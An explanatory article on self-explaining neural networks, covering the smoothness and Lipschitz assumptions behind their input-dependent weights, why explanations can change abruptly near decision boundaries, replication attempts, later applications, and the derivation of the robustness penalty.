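# Self-explaining neural networks, the smoothness assumption, and why explanations can change abruptly near a decision boundary

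## Classifiers, gradients and what smoothness means

A self-explaining neural network is a machine-learning model that produces a prediction and an explanation of that prediction in one computation. It extracts a few quantities, called concepts, from its input, gives each a weight, and combines the weighted concepts into the prediction. The concepts and their weights form the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), two computer scientists at MIT, introduced the design in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. Its simplest form is f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x), where h(x) are the concepts and θ(x) are the weights. The weights look like the coefficients of a linear model, except that they depend on the input. A reader can treat them as coefficients only if they change slowly when the input changes. The assumption that they do is called the smoothness assumption,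 and it is closely related to Lipschitz continuity. It can fail, for instance, near a decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another and the weights can change abruptly.

### From scores to explanations

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of d numbers such as pixel values or a loan applicant's income and debts, and computes a score, also called a logit, for each class. Most neural classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class c the probability exp(f_c) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), where f_c is the score of class c. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the predicted class is the one with the highest score. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) therefore works with the scores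 directly.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. The scores can change gradually across this boundary, one rising as the other falls, so that only the predicted class changes abruptly.

The gradient of a score is the list of its d partial derivatives, which give the rate at which the score rises per unit increase in each feature while the others stay fixed. For a small step s, f(x + s) is approximately f(x) + ∇f(x)·s. This makes the gradient an obvious candidate for an attribution, an explanation that gives each feature or concept a number for its influence on the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as a narrow task within explanation, which also covers examples, rules and counterfactuals. It distinguishes both from interpretability, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or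 modify a model's behaviour from its structure.

A gradient explanation is any attribution built from these derivatives. The simplest is the gradient itself, which is called a saliency map when the input is an image. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. Both are known to have a weakness where the score is flat. They can understate a feature's contribution there, because its derivative is close to zero even if the feature did much to raise the score to that level.

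Saliency maps and the outputs of LIME and SHAP are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes for an already trained model. LIME queries the model at perturbed copies of an input and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP averages how much a feature adds to the prediction over different subsets of the other features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that post-hoc methods may be the only option for an existing model, but prefer building the explanation into the model when the designer has a choice. A self-explaining network displays the same weights it uses to compute the prediction, so nobody has to check whether a second procedure reconstructed them correctly. Whether a reader can interpret those weights as coefficients is a separate question, for which the linear model is the standard.

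### The linear model as the reference case

Suppose a lender scores applicants with f(x) = 2 × income − 3 × debt. Each additional unit of income adds 2 to the score for every applicant, however large the raise. The contribution of income, 2 × income, differs between applicants, but the coefficient is the same for all of them, so the two coefficients fully describe the model.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute the interpretability of a linear model to three features. The inputs have a clear meaning and are often measurements. Each coefficient gives the signed contribution of its input. The contributions are added together, so a reader can consider each one separately.

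On a linear classifier, attribution methods that disagree elsewhere largely agree. According to Wang and colleagues, the main gradient methods all return the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary, up to scaling and a shift, whatever the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that on a linear model, any attribution that satisfies a short list of axioms is exactly gradient times input. One of these axioms, completeness, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score and its value at a chosen baseline input. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) ran LIME and SHAP, two post-hoc methods that only query the model, on two classifiers of the same two-dimensional data. The explanations were stable for the linear classifier. For a two-layer neural network, they varied considerably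 between some neighbouring points, and the two methods often contradicted each other.

When the coefficients vary with the input, each set of coefficients holds only near the input that produced it. Its usefulness depends on how quickly the coefficients change as the input moves away from that point.

### Lipschitz constants

Lipschitz continuity limits how quickly a function's output can change. A function g is Lipschitz continuous if some finite K satisfies ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v. The smallest such K, called the Lipschitz constant, is the tightest upper bound on the ratio of output change to input change. If g is differentiable, has a single output and is defined on all of input space, this constant equals the greatest length its gradient reaches or approaches. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the constants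 of common components, including 1/2 for softmax, which means that the probabilities move at most half as far as the scores do.

A Lipschitz constant is global if it covers all inputs and local if it covers only a neighbourhood. The function x² has slope 2x, so its constant is 2 between −1 and 1 and 20 between −10 and 10, and it has no finite global constant. The gap between local and global constants can be smaller in neural networks. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computed exact constants for a small network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 neurons. The constant was 3.32 with every input between −0.1 and 0.1, 3.61 when that range doubled, and 4.12 when it doubled again. The global constant was 4.23.

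Splittgerber warns that a local Lipschitz constant is easy to confuse with local Lipschitz continuity, which only requires that *some* finite constant exist around each point. The function x² meets this requirement, and Luo and colleagues describe standard self-attention, the component at the core of large language models, as locally but not globally Lipschitz. This is a weak guarantee because the constant near a given input could be a million.

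The local version still makes more sense for explanations, because two very different inputs need not have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimate it by searching near an input for the point that maximises the ratio of explanation change to input change. This gives a lower bound, so a high estimate proves instability, but a low one may only mean that the search missed a point with a higher ratio. Finding the exact value takes a lot of computation even for the score alone. Splittgerber ran the exact algorithm on a network of the shape above with a different activation function, and it had not finished after 12 hours.

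### Smooth scores, smooth gradients, smooth explanations

A claim that a model is "smooth" or "robust" might be about its score, the gradient of its score, or an explanation derived from it. Even in very simple cases, one of these can be smooth or robust when another is not.

The score f(x) = |x|, which has one input feature, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because | |u| − |v| | ≤ |u − v|, so it never changes by more than the input does. But its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. The gradient explanation therefore gives the feature an influence of −1 at x = −0.001 and 1 at x = 0.001, although the score is 0.001 at both points. The ratio of explanation change to input change is 2/0.002 = 1000, and it grows without limit as the two points approach zero from opposite sides, so the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant in any neighbourhood of zero.

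If the score has Lipschitz constant K, no gradient is longer than K, so the gradients at any two inputs can differ by at most 2K. The function |x| reaches that limit. But the Lipschitz bound does not restrict how close together two inputs with such different gradients can be.

Rounding off the corner of |x| helps only a little. The function √(x² + ε²) is differentiable everywhere, is never steeper than 1, and lies close to |x| when ε is small. But its slope still goes from nearly −1 to nearly 1 within a few multiples of ε, and the Lipschitz constant of that slope is 1/ε, which is again 1000 when ε = 0.001. Two neighbouring inputs can therefore still have very different explanations, even though the slope changes continuously.

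A stable gradient does not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant either. The score f(x) = 1000x has a constant gradient but a Lipschitz constant of 1000. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) distinguish stable gradients from stable function values when discussing adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the prediction. Training against these examples aims to stabilize the function values, and may stabilize the gradient only indirectly.

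An explanation can be continuous even where the gradient it uses jumps. The gradient of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, but gradient times input equals |x|, which is continuous. The jump disappears because the input is zero at the corner. For |x − 1|, the corner is at x = 1, and gradient times input jumps from −1 to 1 there.

In an early example from image classification, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took a photograph that a network had labelled "bull mastiff" and searched for the small perturbation that would most disturb its saliency map. The two pictures looked almost identical and the probabilities were 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet the maps looked very different. Because they searched for the worst case, the result shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates model sensitivity from explanation sensitivity because an explanation can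 change even when the prediction barely does. It adds that a faithful explanation of an oversensitive model will also be oversensitive.

### Linear regions

Corners like the one in |x| are common in networks that use the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such neurons produce |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In a larger network, once it is fixed which neurons are on (z > 0) and which are off, the whole network is a single linear function. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a flat-sided linear region. The gradient is constant inside the region and can jump at its walls, but it doesn't always. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) also switches neurons at zero but equals x on both sides, and Lee and colleagues note that neighbouring regions of a network may share their coefficients in this way. They also give the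 distance to the nearest wall, which is the smallest value, over all neurons, of |z| divided by the length of the gradient of z. The gradient of the network cannot change within that radius.

*On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the difference between the gradients of adjacent regions as a substitute for the second derivative, which is zero inside every region and so cannot measure the bends between regions. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) explains that all class scores of a network share one set of linear regions, so crossing a single boundary between regions can change the gradient of every score at once. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy network for the exclusive-or function that has three regions. It also cites experiments in which the number of regions grows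 as the number of ReLU neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, which is often a thousand or more for image classifiers.

The boundaries of linear regions differ from decision boundaries. For example, suppose a two-class classifier has scores |x| and 1. The predicted class changes at x = −1 and x = 1, but the gradient of each score is constant near both points. The gradient of |x| jumps at x = 0, well inside the region where the classifier predicts the second class.

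### Why stability matters, and why it is not enough

Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue first that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant nearby. Their second argument concerns how people use explanations. An applicant who learns that income has a coefficient of 2 will expect a slightly higher income to raise the score accordingly. That expectation is correct only if the coefficient stays about the same at the higher income. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, also report a fairness argument that similar people should get similar options for changing a decision. Sarpong and Commey list both continuity and a finite Lipschitz constant among the axioms that researchers have proposed for attributions, and say that raw gradients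 satisfy neither in practice.

How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. An engineer debugging the classifier needs the explanation to include that noise, even though it is erratic. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the pictures is better served by an explanation that leaves the noise out, which may have to be more stable than the model itself.

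A stronger claim is that robustness helps to establish faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues along these lines. But stability alone does not establish faithfulness. Suppose a method assigns 1 to income and 0 to everything else, for every applicant and every model. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so no method can be more stable, but its output contains no information about any model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) observes that a constant explanation is always optimal if low sensitivity is the only goal.

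They therefore pair sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity. It compares the change in score that the attribution implies for a given input change with the change that actually occurs, and averages the squared error over many input changes. For a linear model, the list of coefficients is a constant explanation that scores zero on both measures. No constant explanation can do this for |x|, because a number that fits the slope on one side of zero has the wrong sign on the other.

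## How a self-explaining neural network produces its prediction and explanation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive their design by relaxing a linear model in three steps. At each step, they work out what must hold for a reader to keep interpreting the weights as coefficients.

### From fixed coefficients to a self-explaining model

The design starts from a linear model, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀, which uses the same weights for every input. The first change is to let the weights depend on the input and compute them with a deep neural network, so that f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx (leaving out the constant). This removes nearly all limits on what the model can represent. For any score function f and any nonzero input x, setting θ(x) = f(x)x/‖x‖² gives θ(x)ᵀx = f(x), so even an ordinary black-box classifier fits this form. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that without further constraints their model is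 no more interpretable than any other deep network.

The weights are not unique either. Under the lender's rule of 2 × income − 3 × debt, an applicant with one unit of each has a score of −1. Weights of 102 and −103 give this applicant the same score. Training for accuracy alone doesn't favour either pair, so the network could use one pair for this applicant and the other for an almost identical applicant. This is why the smoothness assumption requires θ(x) to vary slowly.

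The second step replaces the raw features with concepts, which gives f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x). Individual pixels mean little to people; a doctor examining a scan for cancer, for example, looks for properties such as the irregularity or elongation of the tissue. Each concept hᵢ(x) is a single number that measures how strongly such a property is present. A designer can obtain concepts by summing groups of input features, using feature extractors built by experts, measuring the input's distance from a few reference examples, or training a network to find them. Setting h(x) = x recovers the raw features. The coefficients θᵢ(x) must now vary slowly relative to the concepts rather than the raw features, because the model should be locally linear in h(x).

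In the third step, a more general function g, called the aggregator, replaces the sum. It combines the k products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) into the score. The full definition of a self-explaining model has five conditions, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola number P1 to P5:

- **P1.** The aggregator is monotone and treats its arguments separately, so the effect of one product on the score does not depend on the values of the others.
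- **P2.** Increasing any product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) never lowers the score.
- **P3.** Around every input there is a neighbourhood in which θ changes by at most some constant L times the change in h. The constant and the size of the neighbourhood may differ between inputs.
- **P4.** Each concept is an interpretable representation of the input.
- **P5.** The number of concepts, k, is small.

The explanation of a prediction is the set of k pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). Linear models, generalised linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers belong to this class of models. A model in this class is called a self-explaining neural network (SENN) when a neural network computes θ.

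The designer satisfies P1 and P2 by choosing a suitable g, such as a sum or a weighted sum with positive weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the plain sum in all their experiments. They encourage P3, the smoothness assumption, with a penalty during training. They leave P4 and P5, which have no mathematical test, to the designer's judgement about the application, although P4 matters as much as P3 to anyone reading the explanation.

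### One input, three concepts, two classes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is a 7 or a 2. The concept encoder, which computes h, reduces the image to three numbers: 2.0 for a diagonal stroke, 0.2 for a bar at the top and −1.0 for a line along the bottom. The negative value means the image has less of a bottom line than usual. A separate relevance network, which computes θ, receives the same image and outputs one weight per concept and class, six in total. For each class, the aggregator multiplies each concept's value by its weight and adds the products to get the class's score.

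| Concept | h | θ for "7" | θh for "7" | θ for "2" | θh for "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Top bar | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Bottom line | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Score | | | 2.7 | | 0.3 |

Softmax turns the scores of 2.7 and 0.3 into probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08, so the network predicts a 7. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola present the relevance scores for the predicted class as the explanation. Here those scores are 0.8, 3.0 and −0.5.

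Someone who looks only at those three relevance scores will misread the prediction. The top bar has by far the largest relevance score, but the image contains so little of it that it adds just 0.6 to the score for "7", while the diagonal stroke adds 1.6. The bottom line has a negative relevance score but still raises the score for "7", because its concept value is also negative. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues, 2020), a student re-implementation of the design at the University of Amsterdam, points out that a concept's contribution is the product θᵢhᵢ and that looking at the relevance scores alone makes no sense. A relevance score measures how much the score for "7" would change if the image contained slightly more of the concept, provided that θ stays about the same.

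The products for the predicted class also don't show how each concept affects the other classes' scores, which matters because a classifier chooses by comparing scores. The bottom line makes the smallest contribution to "7", at 0.5, but it lowers the score for "2" by 0.9, so it accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points that separate the classes. The diagonal stroke contributes most to "7" but accounts for only 0.6 of those points, because it also raises the score for "2". *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) introduced a measure of this called the sway score, which is a concept's contribution to the chosen option minus its largest contribution to any other option. With two classes, the sway scores add up to the gap between the two class scores. With more classes, they can add up to less, because the other class with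 the largest contribution may differ from concept to concept.

### How the network learns its concepts

When no expert can supply concepts, the network learns them along with its other components. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want these concepts to have three properties and use a separate method for each.

The first property is fidelity, which means that the concepts should preserve the relevant information in the input. To encourage this, h is trained as the first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, which compresses the input into a few numbers. The second half, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct the input from those numbers. If the reconstruction is good, the numbers must contain most of the information in the input.

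Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to describe any one input. A sparsity penalty encourages this by pushing most concept values towards zero for each input.

Grounding means that a person should be able to understand each concept immediately. A learned concept has no name, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola display the few training examples with the highest values of that concept and leave the reader to work out what the examples have in common. They also suggest generating inputs that activate only one concept, or displaying the filters a convolutional network has learned, but they did not try either.

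The full training loss has three terms:

L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

L_y is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the prediction matches the correct label y. L_θ is the robustness penalty ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖, which is meant to ensure P3. L_h measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the input, and Elbaghdadi and colleagues include the sparsity penalty in it. The constants λ and ξ weight the second and third terms relative to the first. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the relevance network together.

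This loss has no term for grounding, the requirement that people can recognise the concepts. Training rewards concepts that help classify the image and from which the decoder can rebuild it, whether or not a person can recognise them. Most of the model's capacity is in the relevance network. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the concept encoder had two convolutional layers, while the relevance network had five, followed by several fully connected ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed it this way so that the model would remain powerful even with trivial concepts. As a result, most of the computation goes into producing the weights, and the explanation doesn't show how the network produces them.

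### Accuracy and faithfulness in the 2018 experiments

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.11% of test images correctly without the robustness penalty and 98.7% with the largest penalty tried (λ = 1). The version whose explanations appear in the paper reached 99.03%. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the network reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. The COMPAS labels are risk scores from a company's proprietary algorithm, so the network predicted those scores rather than who reoffended. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as on par with regularised models of the same size, though larger networks were already far more accurate in 2018. The results support only the claim that the self-explaining form loses little accuracy on small and easy datasets.

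For MNIST, the explanations used a few concepts. One had a strong positive influence on both of the digits shown, and the examples that activated it most were mostly sevens and shared diagonal strokes. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mostly corresponded to dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. The network misclassified one deer as a ship and, judging by the explanation, a blue background seemed to count against "deer". This would help someone debug the model, but it depends on how the reader interprets the example images.

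Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested faithfulness, meaning whether concepts with high relevance scores matter to the prediction. The usual test removes a feature and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. With an ordinary image classifier, "removing" a pixel means painting it black or replacing it with an average, which produces an unnatural image. In a self-explaining network, setting θᵢ to zero removes a concept without altering the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this for each concept and computed the correlation between the relevance scores and the resulting changes in the prediction. They ran the test on several small tabular datasets, with LIME and SHAP for comparison, and on MNIST with learned concepts, and report that their models did better.

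This test is hard to interpret for a network of this kind. With the sum as aggregator, setting θᵢ to zero changes the score by exactly θᵢhᵢ, so the products are faithful to the score by construction and need no experiment. The relevance scores alone can do badly for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, because the test leaves out the concept values and the scores of the other class. In the invented example above, removing the diagonal stroke, the top bar and the bottom line lowers the probability of "7" by about 0.06, 0.04 and 0.19. The correlation between these drops and the relevance scores of 0.8, 3.0 and −0.5 is −0.86, although the network used exactly those scores as its weights.

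### Attempts to reproduce the explanations

Elbaghdadi and colleagues rebuilt the network from scratch because the available code was unofficial and appeared to contain a major bug. Their accuracies were close to the originals, at 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, but they note that both datasets are too simple to show that the design can compete with the best black-box models. As they increased the robustness penalty, accuracy fell considerably more steeply than it had in 2018.

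The explanations were the larger problem, because examples whose explanation made sense were hard to find and did not represent what the network usually produced. Elbaghdadi and colleagues conclude that good explanations are "in that sense, not reproducible", but they think it would be too harsh to call the original results invalid. Judging whether an explanation makes sense is subjective, and the 2018 paper showed only a few explanations.

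They attribute much of the trouble to how the network learns and displays its concepts. Illustrating a concept with the inputs that have its highest values is arbitrary, because the inputs with the lowest values might suggest a different meaning. Sparsity limits how many concepts are active at once but does not stop them from overlapping. For example, one concept could respond to both the thickness and the roundness of a digit, so no single name would fit it.

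Their variant, DiSENN (disentangled SENN), replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE. A variational autoencoder (VAE) maps each input to a probability distribution over concept values instead of a single point, and a term in its loss pulls these distributions towards a standard Gaussian, whose dimensions are independent. The factor β strengthens that pull to encourage each concept to capture one independent source of variation, such as the width or slant of a digit. DiSENN also displays concepts differently. It encodes an image, varies one concept while holding the others fixed, and decodes each result to produce a row of images in which only that concept changes. In one such row for an image of a 7, a round blob opened at the left to form a 7 and then became a diagonal stroke. This concept contributed positively to "7" and negatively to "5". However, two of the concepts in the same explanation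 still visibly overlapped, and Elbaghdadi and colleagues say that further progress depends on research into disentanglement.

Others have reached similar conclusions. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post about another student project, argues that a plain autoencoder does not by itself deliver any of the three desired properties. The project used two variational autoencoders, one for the style of a digit and one for the concepts, so that the concepts would not have to encode details irrelevant to the class. Accuracy stayed about the same. When decoding concept values with added noise, this version produced recognisable digits more often than the original design did, but its concepts were not clearly more distinct. Gandini and Genoni, in *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, compared the network on MNIST with LIME and with Integrated Gradients,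 a post-hoc method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. They found that the self-explaining network failed to give meaningful explanations, while the two post-hoc methods did better. Their comparison was mainly qualitative, and it is not a fully independent replication because it used the code of Elbaghdadi and colleagues.

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, tried to make the concepts easier to understand by adding contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to inputs that belong together. They report higher accuracy than the conventional design. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, doubt that self-explaining networks should use learned concepts. The last layer of an ordinary network already combines learned features linearly, with fixed weights, so its only black box is the part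 that produces the features. A self-explaining network with learned concepts adds a second black box, which produces the weights. They therefore call its added value "questionable" and propose keeping the input-dependent weights but applying them to features that the user specifies, such as the pixels themselves.

In their own experiments on synthetic images, where they knew which pixels were relevant, one version of their network classified accurately, but its weights identified the relevant pixels hardly better than chance. The weights identified them much better in versions whose final layers preserved the spatial structure of the image. So weights on perfectly clear features can still be meaningless to a reader, even when the model uses them to compute its prediction.

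### Later uses

Most later applications have kept the relevance network but replaced the learned concepts with the input variables, which already have names, by setting h(x) = x.

Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, applied the idea to time series. One variable Granger-causes another if its past values help to predict the other's future. Their model predicts each variable as a weighted sum of earlier values of all the variables, with weights that depend on those earlier values. They replaced the robustness penalty with one on the change in the weights from one time step to the next. If that penalty forced the change to zero, the model would be an ordinary linear one. On simulated populations of predators and prey, the signs of the weights identified positive effects with a balanced accuracy of 0.932 and negative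 effects with 0.999, where 0.5 is chance. A linear model scored 0.845 and 0.781. Because the simulation's equations fix the true signs, these results are better evidence that the weights carry real information than a plausible-looking explanation of a digit would be. On simulated brain-scan data, however, a competing method was clearly better at finding which variables influence which.

*CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) applies self-explaining networks to survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death. The standard Cox model gives each patient a risk of exp(wᵀx) times a baseline that changes over time, with the same weights w for everyone. CoxSE replaces w with w(x), the output of a neural network trained with the Cox model's usual loss, the robustness penalty and a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards zero. The researchers used the concordance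 index, the probability that a model ranks two patients' risks in the correct order, to compare CoxSE with the linear Cox model, a black-box network called DeepSurv, and CoxNAM, which adds up separate functions of each feature and so cannot represent interactions between features.

| Model | US cancer registry (458,117 patients) | Synthetic data with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Cox | 80.05 | 50.01 |
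| CoxNAM | 83.86 | 70.84 |
| DeepSurv | 84.35 | 77.92 |
| CoxSE | 84.37 | 77.93 |

CoxSE matched the black-box network on both datasets, and its explanations were more stable than those of CoxNAM or of DeepSurv with SHAP. Alabdallah and colleagues credit the robustness penalty for the stability. But tuning set the penalty's weight to 0.5 on synthetic data with a linear pattern and to only 0.00001 on the cancer registry, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed on the registry. Because every feature in CoxSE feeds into every weight, irrelevant features can disturb the weights of relevant ones. On medium-sized datasets with two relevant features and eight irrelevant ones, CoxNAM separated the relevant from the irrelevant better than CoxSE did.

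*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) describes a looser adaptation, a network that predicts the next activity in a business process. Its explanation is a subset of the inputs that is sufficient for the prediction, instead of a weight for each input.

Nowosadko and colleagues, at Ericsson Research, used a self-explaining network to make decisions instead of classifications. In their simulation, three phones move among three base stations, and at each step the network decides which connection each phone should open or close, based on 13 named quantities such as signal strength and the load on each station. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards decisions that lead to a good connection. Over 15 test episodes, the mean return was 1.805 for the self-explaining network, 1.803 for an ordinary deep network and 1.428 for the best hand-written rule.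 The ordinary network had the higher median, 1.890 against 1.807. The standard deviations were 0.2 or more, so these results do not show which network is better, but both clearly beat the rule.

To describe the network's general behaviour, Nowosadko and colleagues grouped similar decisions by their sway scores and averaged the scores within each group. The averages correlated strongly with attributions from two gradient-based post-hoc methods, one of which is gradient times input. They treat this as validation, but some agreement is expected because, with h(x) = x, the robustness penalty pushes θ(x) towards the gradient of the score, and so pushes θᵢxᵢ towards gradient times input. This happens whether or not either is a good explanation. They found that increasing λ lowered returns but made the groups of decisions clearer. The main limitation they name is that the quality of the explanations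 is sensitive to λ, which designers currently have to tune by experiment.

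## The smoothness condition and the training penalty meant to enforce it

Condition P3 limits how much the relevance scores θ may change when the concepts h change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola state it as an inequality, but they train the network with the robustness penalty instead, which is easier to compute and controls a different quantity.

### Difference-boundedness, global and local

In the global form of the condition, θ is difference-bounded by h if there is a single number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

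‖θ(x) − θ(y)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(y)‖.

Ordinary Lipschitz continuity would bound the change in the weights by a multiple of ‖x − y‖. This condition uses the change in the concepts, ‖h(x) − h(y)‖, so a change to the input that alters no concept cannot change the weights. The two conditions are the same when h(x) = x. If h has a Lipschitz constant K, the global condition also makes θ Lipschitz continuous, with a constant of at most LK. If h changes abruptly, θ may do so too.

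Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered the global form too strict. Real data often lie on thin, irregularly shaped parts of the input space, so a single bound for all inputs might restrict the model more than necessary. They also only wanted the weights to be consistent for neighbouring inputs. P3 is therefore the local form, which requires ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ only for inputs x within some positive radius δ of x₀.

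L and δ may vary with x₀, and P3 sets no maximum for L and no minimum for δ. A lender's model could therefore satisfy P3 with an L of 1 for most applicants, an L of 10,000 for applicants near a decision boundary, and a δ smaller than the difference between any two real people.

When h(x) = x, P3 excludes only jumps and infinitely steep slopes in θ. Any differentiable θ satisfies it, because close to x₀ the function changes at roughly the rate given by its derivative, and any L slightly above that rate will do. Networks of ReLU or sigmoid units satisfy even the global form before training, since their steepness always has a finite maximum. P3 is therefore informative only when we know how large L and δ are.

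With learned concepts, the same condition is very strict. Suppose h compresses the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit into 5 concepts. At any image where h is differentiable, the concepts have a rate of change of zero in at least 779 independent directions. P3 requires θ to have a rate of change of zero in those directions too, whatever L is, because L times zero is zero. But the relevance network takes the pixels directly as input, and nothing in its architecture prevents θ from depending on information that h discards, so an ordinary network will almost certainly violate P3.

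NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2018 and published its reviews. One reviewer raised another objection to the local condition, arguing that it makes the model interpretable only in a very small region around the current input, while someone who asks why an input received its prediction usually wants to compare it with the rest of the data. The objection seems partly right, though it applies to any explanation that reports a local slope.

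Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this complaint in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other inputs more than the prediction alone does. If someone knows only that a score function is differentiable, its gradient at one input is uninformative, because functions with that same gradient can behave in practically any way elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the function comes from a class with low gradients and low curvature (how fast the gradient changes). Their theorem is about post-hoc explanations, but much the same applies to relevance scores that serve as local slopes. P3 guarantees that some L exists, but a reader needs its value to draw conclusions about a neighbouring input.

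### Deriving the penalty by the chain rule

The derivation starts from a model with constant weights θ and a plain sum as the aggregator. Its score is θᵀz, where z = h(x) is the list of concept values, so the derivative of the score with respect to each concept is that concept's weight, or ∇_z f = θ.

In a self-explaining network the weights vary, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want this equality to hold approximately around each input, so that θ(x₀) ≈ ∇_z f. They cannot easily enforce this directly, because the network computes its score from x and not from z alone. The chain rule offers a way round. If the input affects the score only through the concepts, then

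∇ₓf(x) = ∇_z f · Jₕ(x),

where Jₕ(x) has a row for each concept and a column for each input feature, and each entry is the rate at which that concept changes with that feature. Putting θ(x) in the place of ∇_z f gives

∇ₓf(x) ≈ θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x).

Neural-network software can compute every term in this line with automatic differentiation, the technique it uses for training. The robustness penalty is the length of the difference between the two sides.

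The derivation treats the weights as constant, which they aren't. The product rule gives the exact gradient of f = θᵀh, with J_θ(x) as the matrix of derivatives of θ:

∇ₓf(x) = θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) + h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x).

The penalty subtracts the first term on the right, so what remains is

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖ = ‖J_θ(x)ᵀh(x)‖.

With h(x) = x, the penalty is ‖J_θ(x)ᵀx‖. The Lipschitz constant of θ, by contrast, depends only on J_θ. It is the largest factor by which J_θ stretches a small step, taken over all inputs. The penalty multiplies the change in each weight by the current value of its concept and adds up the results, so large changes in the weights can cancel.

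### What a small penalty secures

A model with one feature, f(x) = x², can be written as θ(x)x with θ(x) = x. At x = 3, the explanation shows a weight of 3, but the score rises at a rate of 6 per unit. The penalty at this input is the difference, 3. When the penalty is zero, the displayed weights correctly predict the effect of a very small change in the input.

The penalty makes the weights much less arbitrary. The lender's rule of 2 × income − 3 × debt also equals (2 + c × debt) × income + (−3 − c × income) × debt, for any c. With c = 100, an applicant with one unit of each gets the weights 102 and −103. The true slopes are still 2 and −3, so the penalty for this applicant is 100√2, or about 141, and it disappears only when c = 0. Training with the penalty therefore favours 2 and −3, the weights a reader would want.

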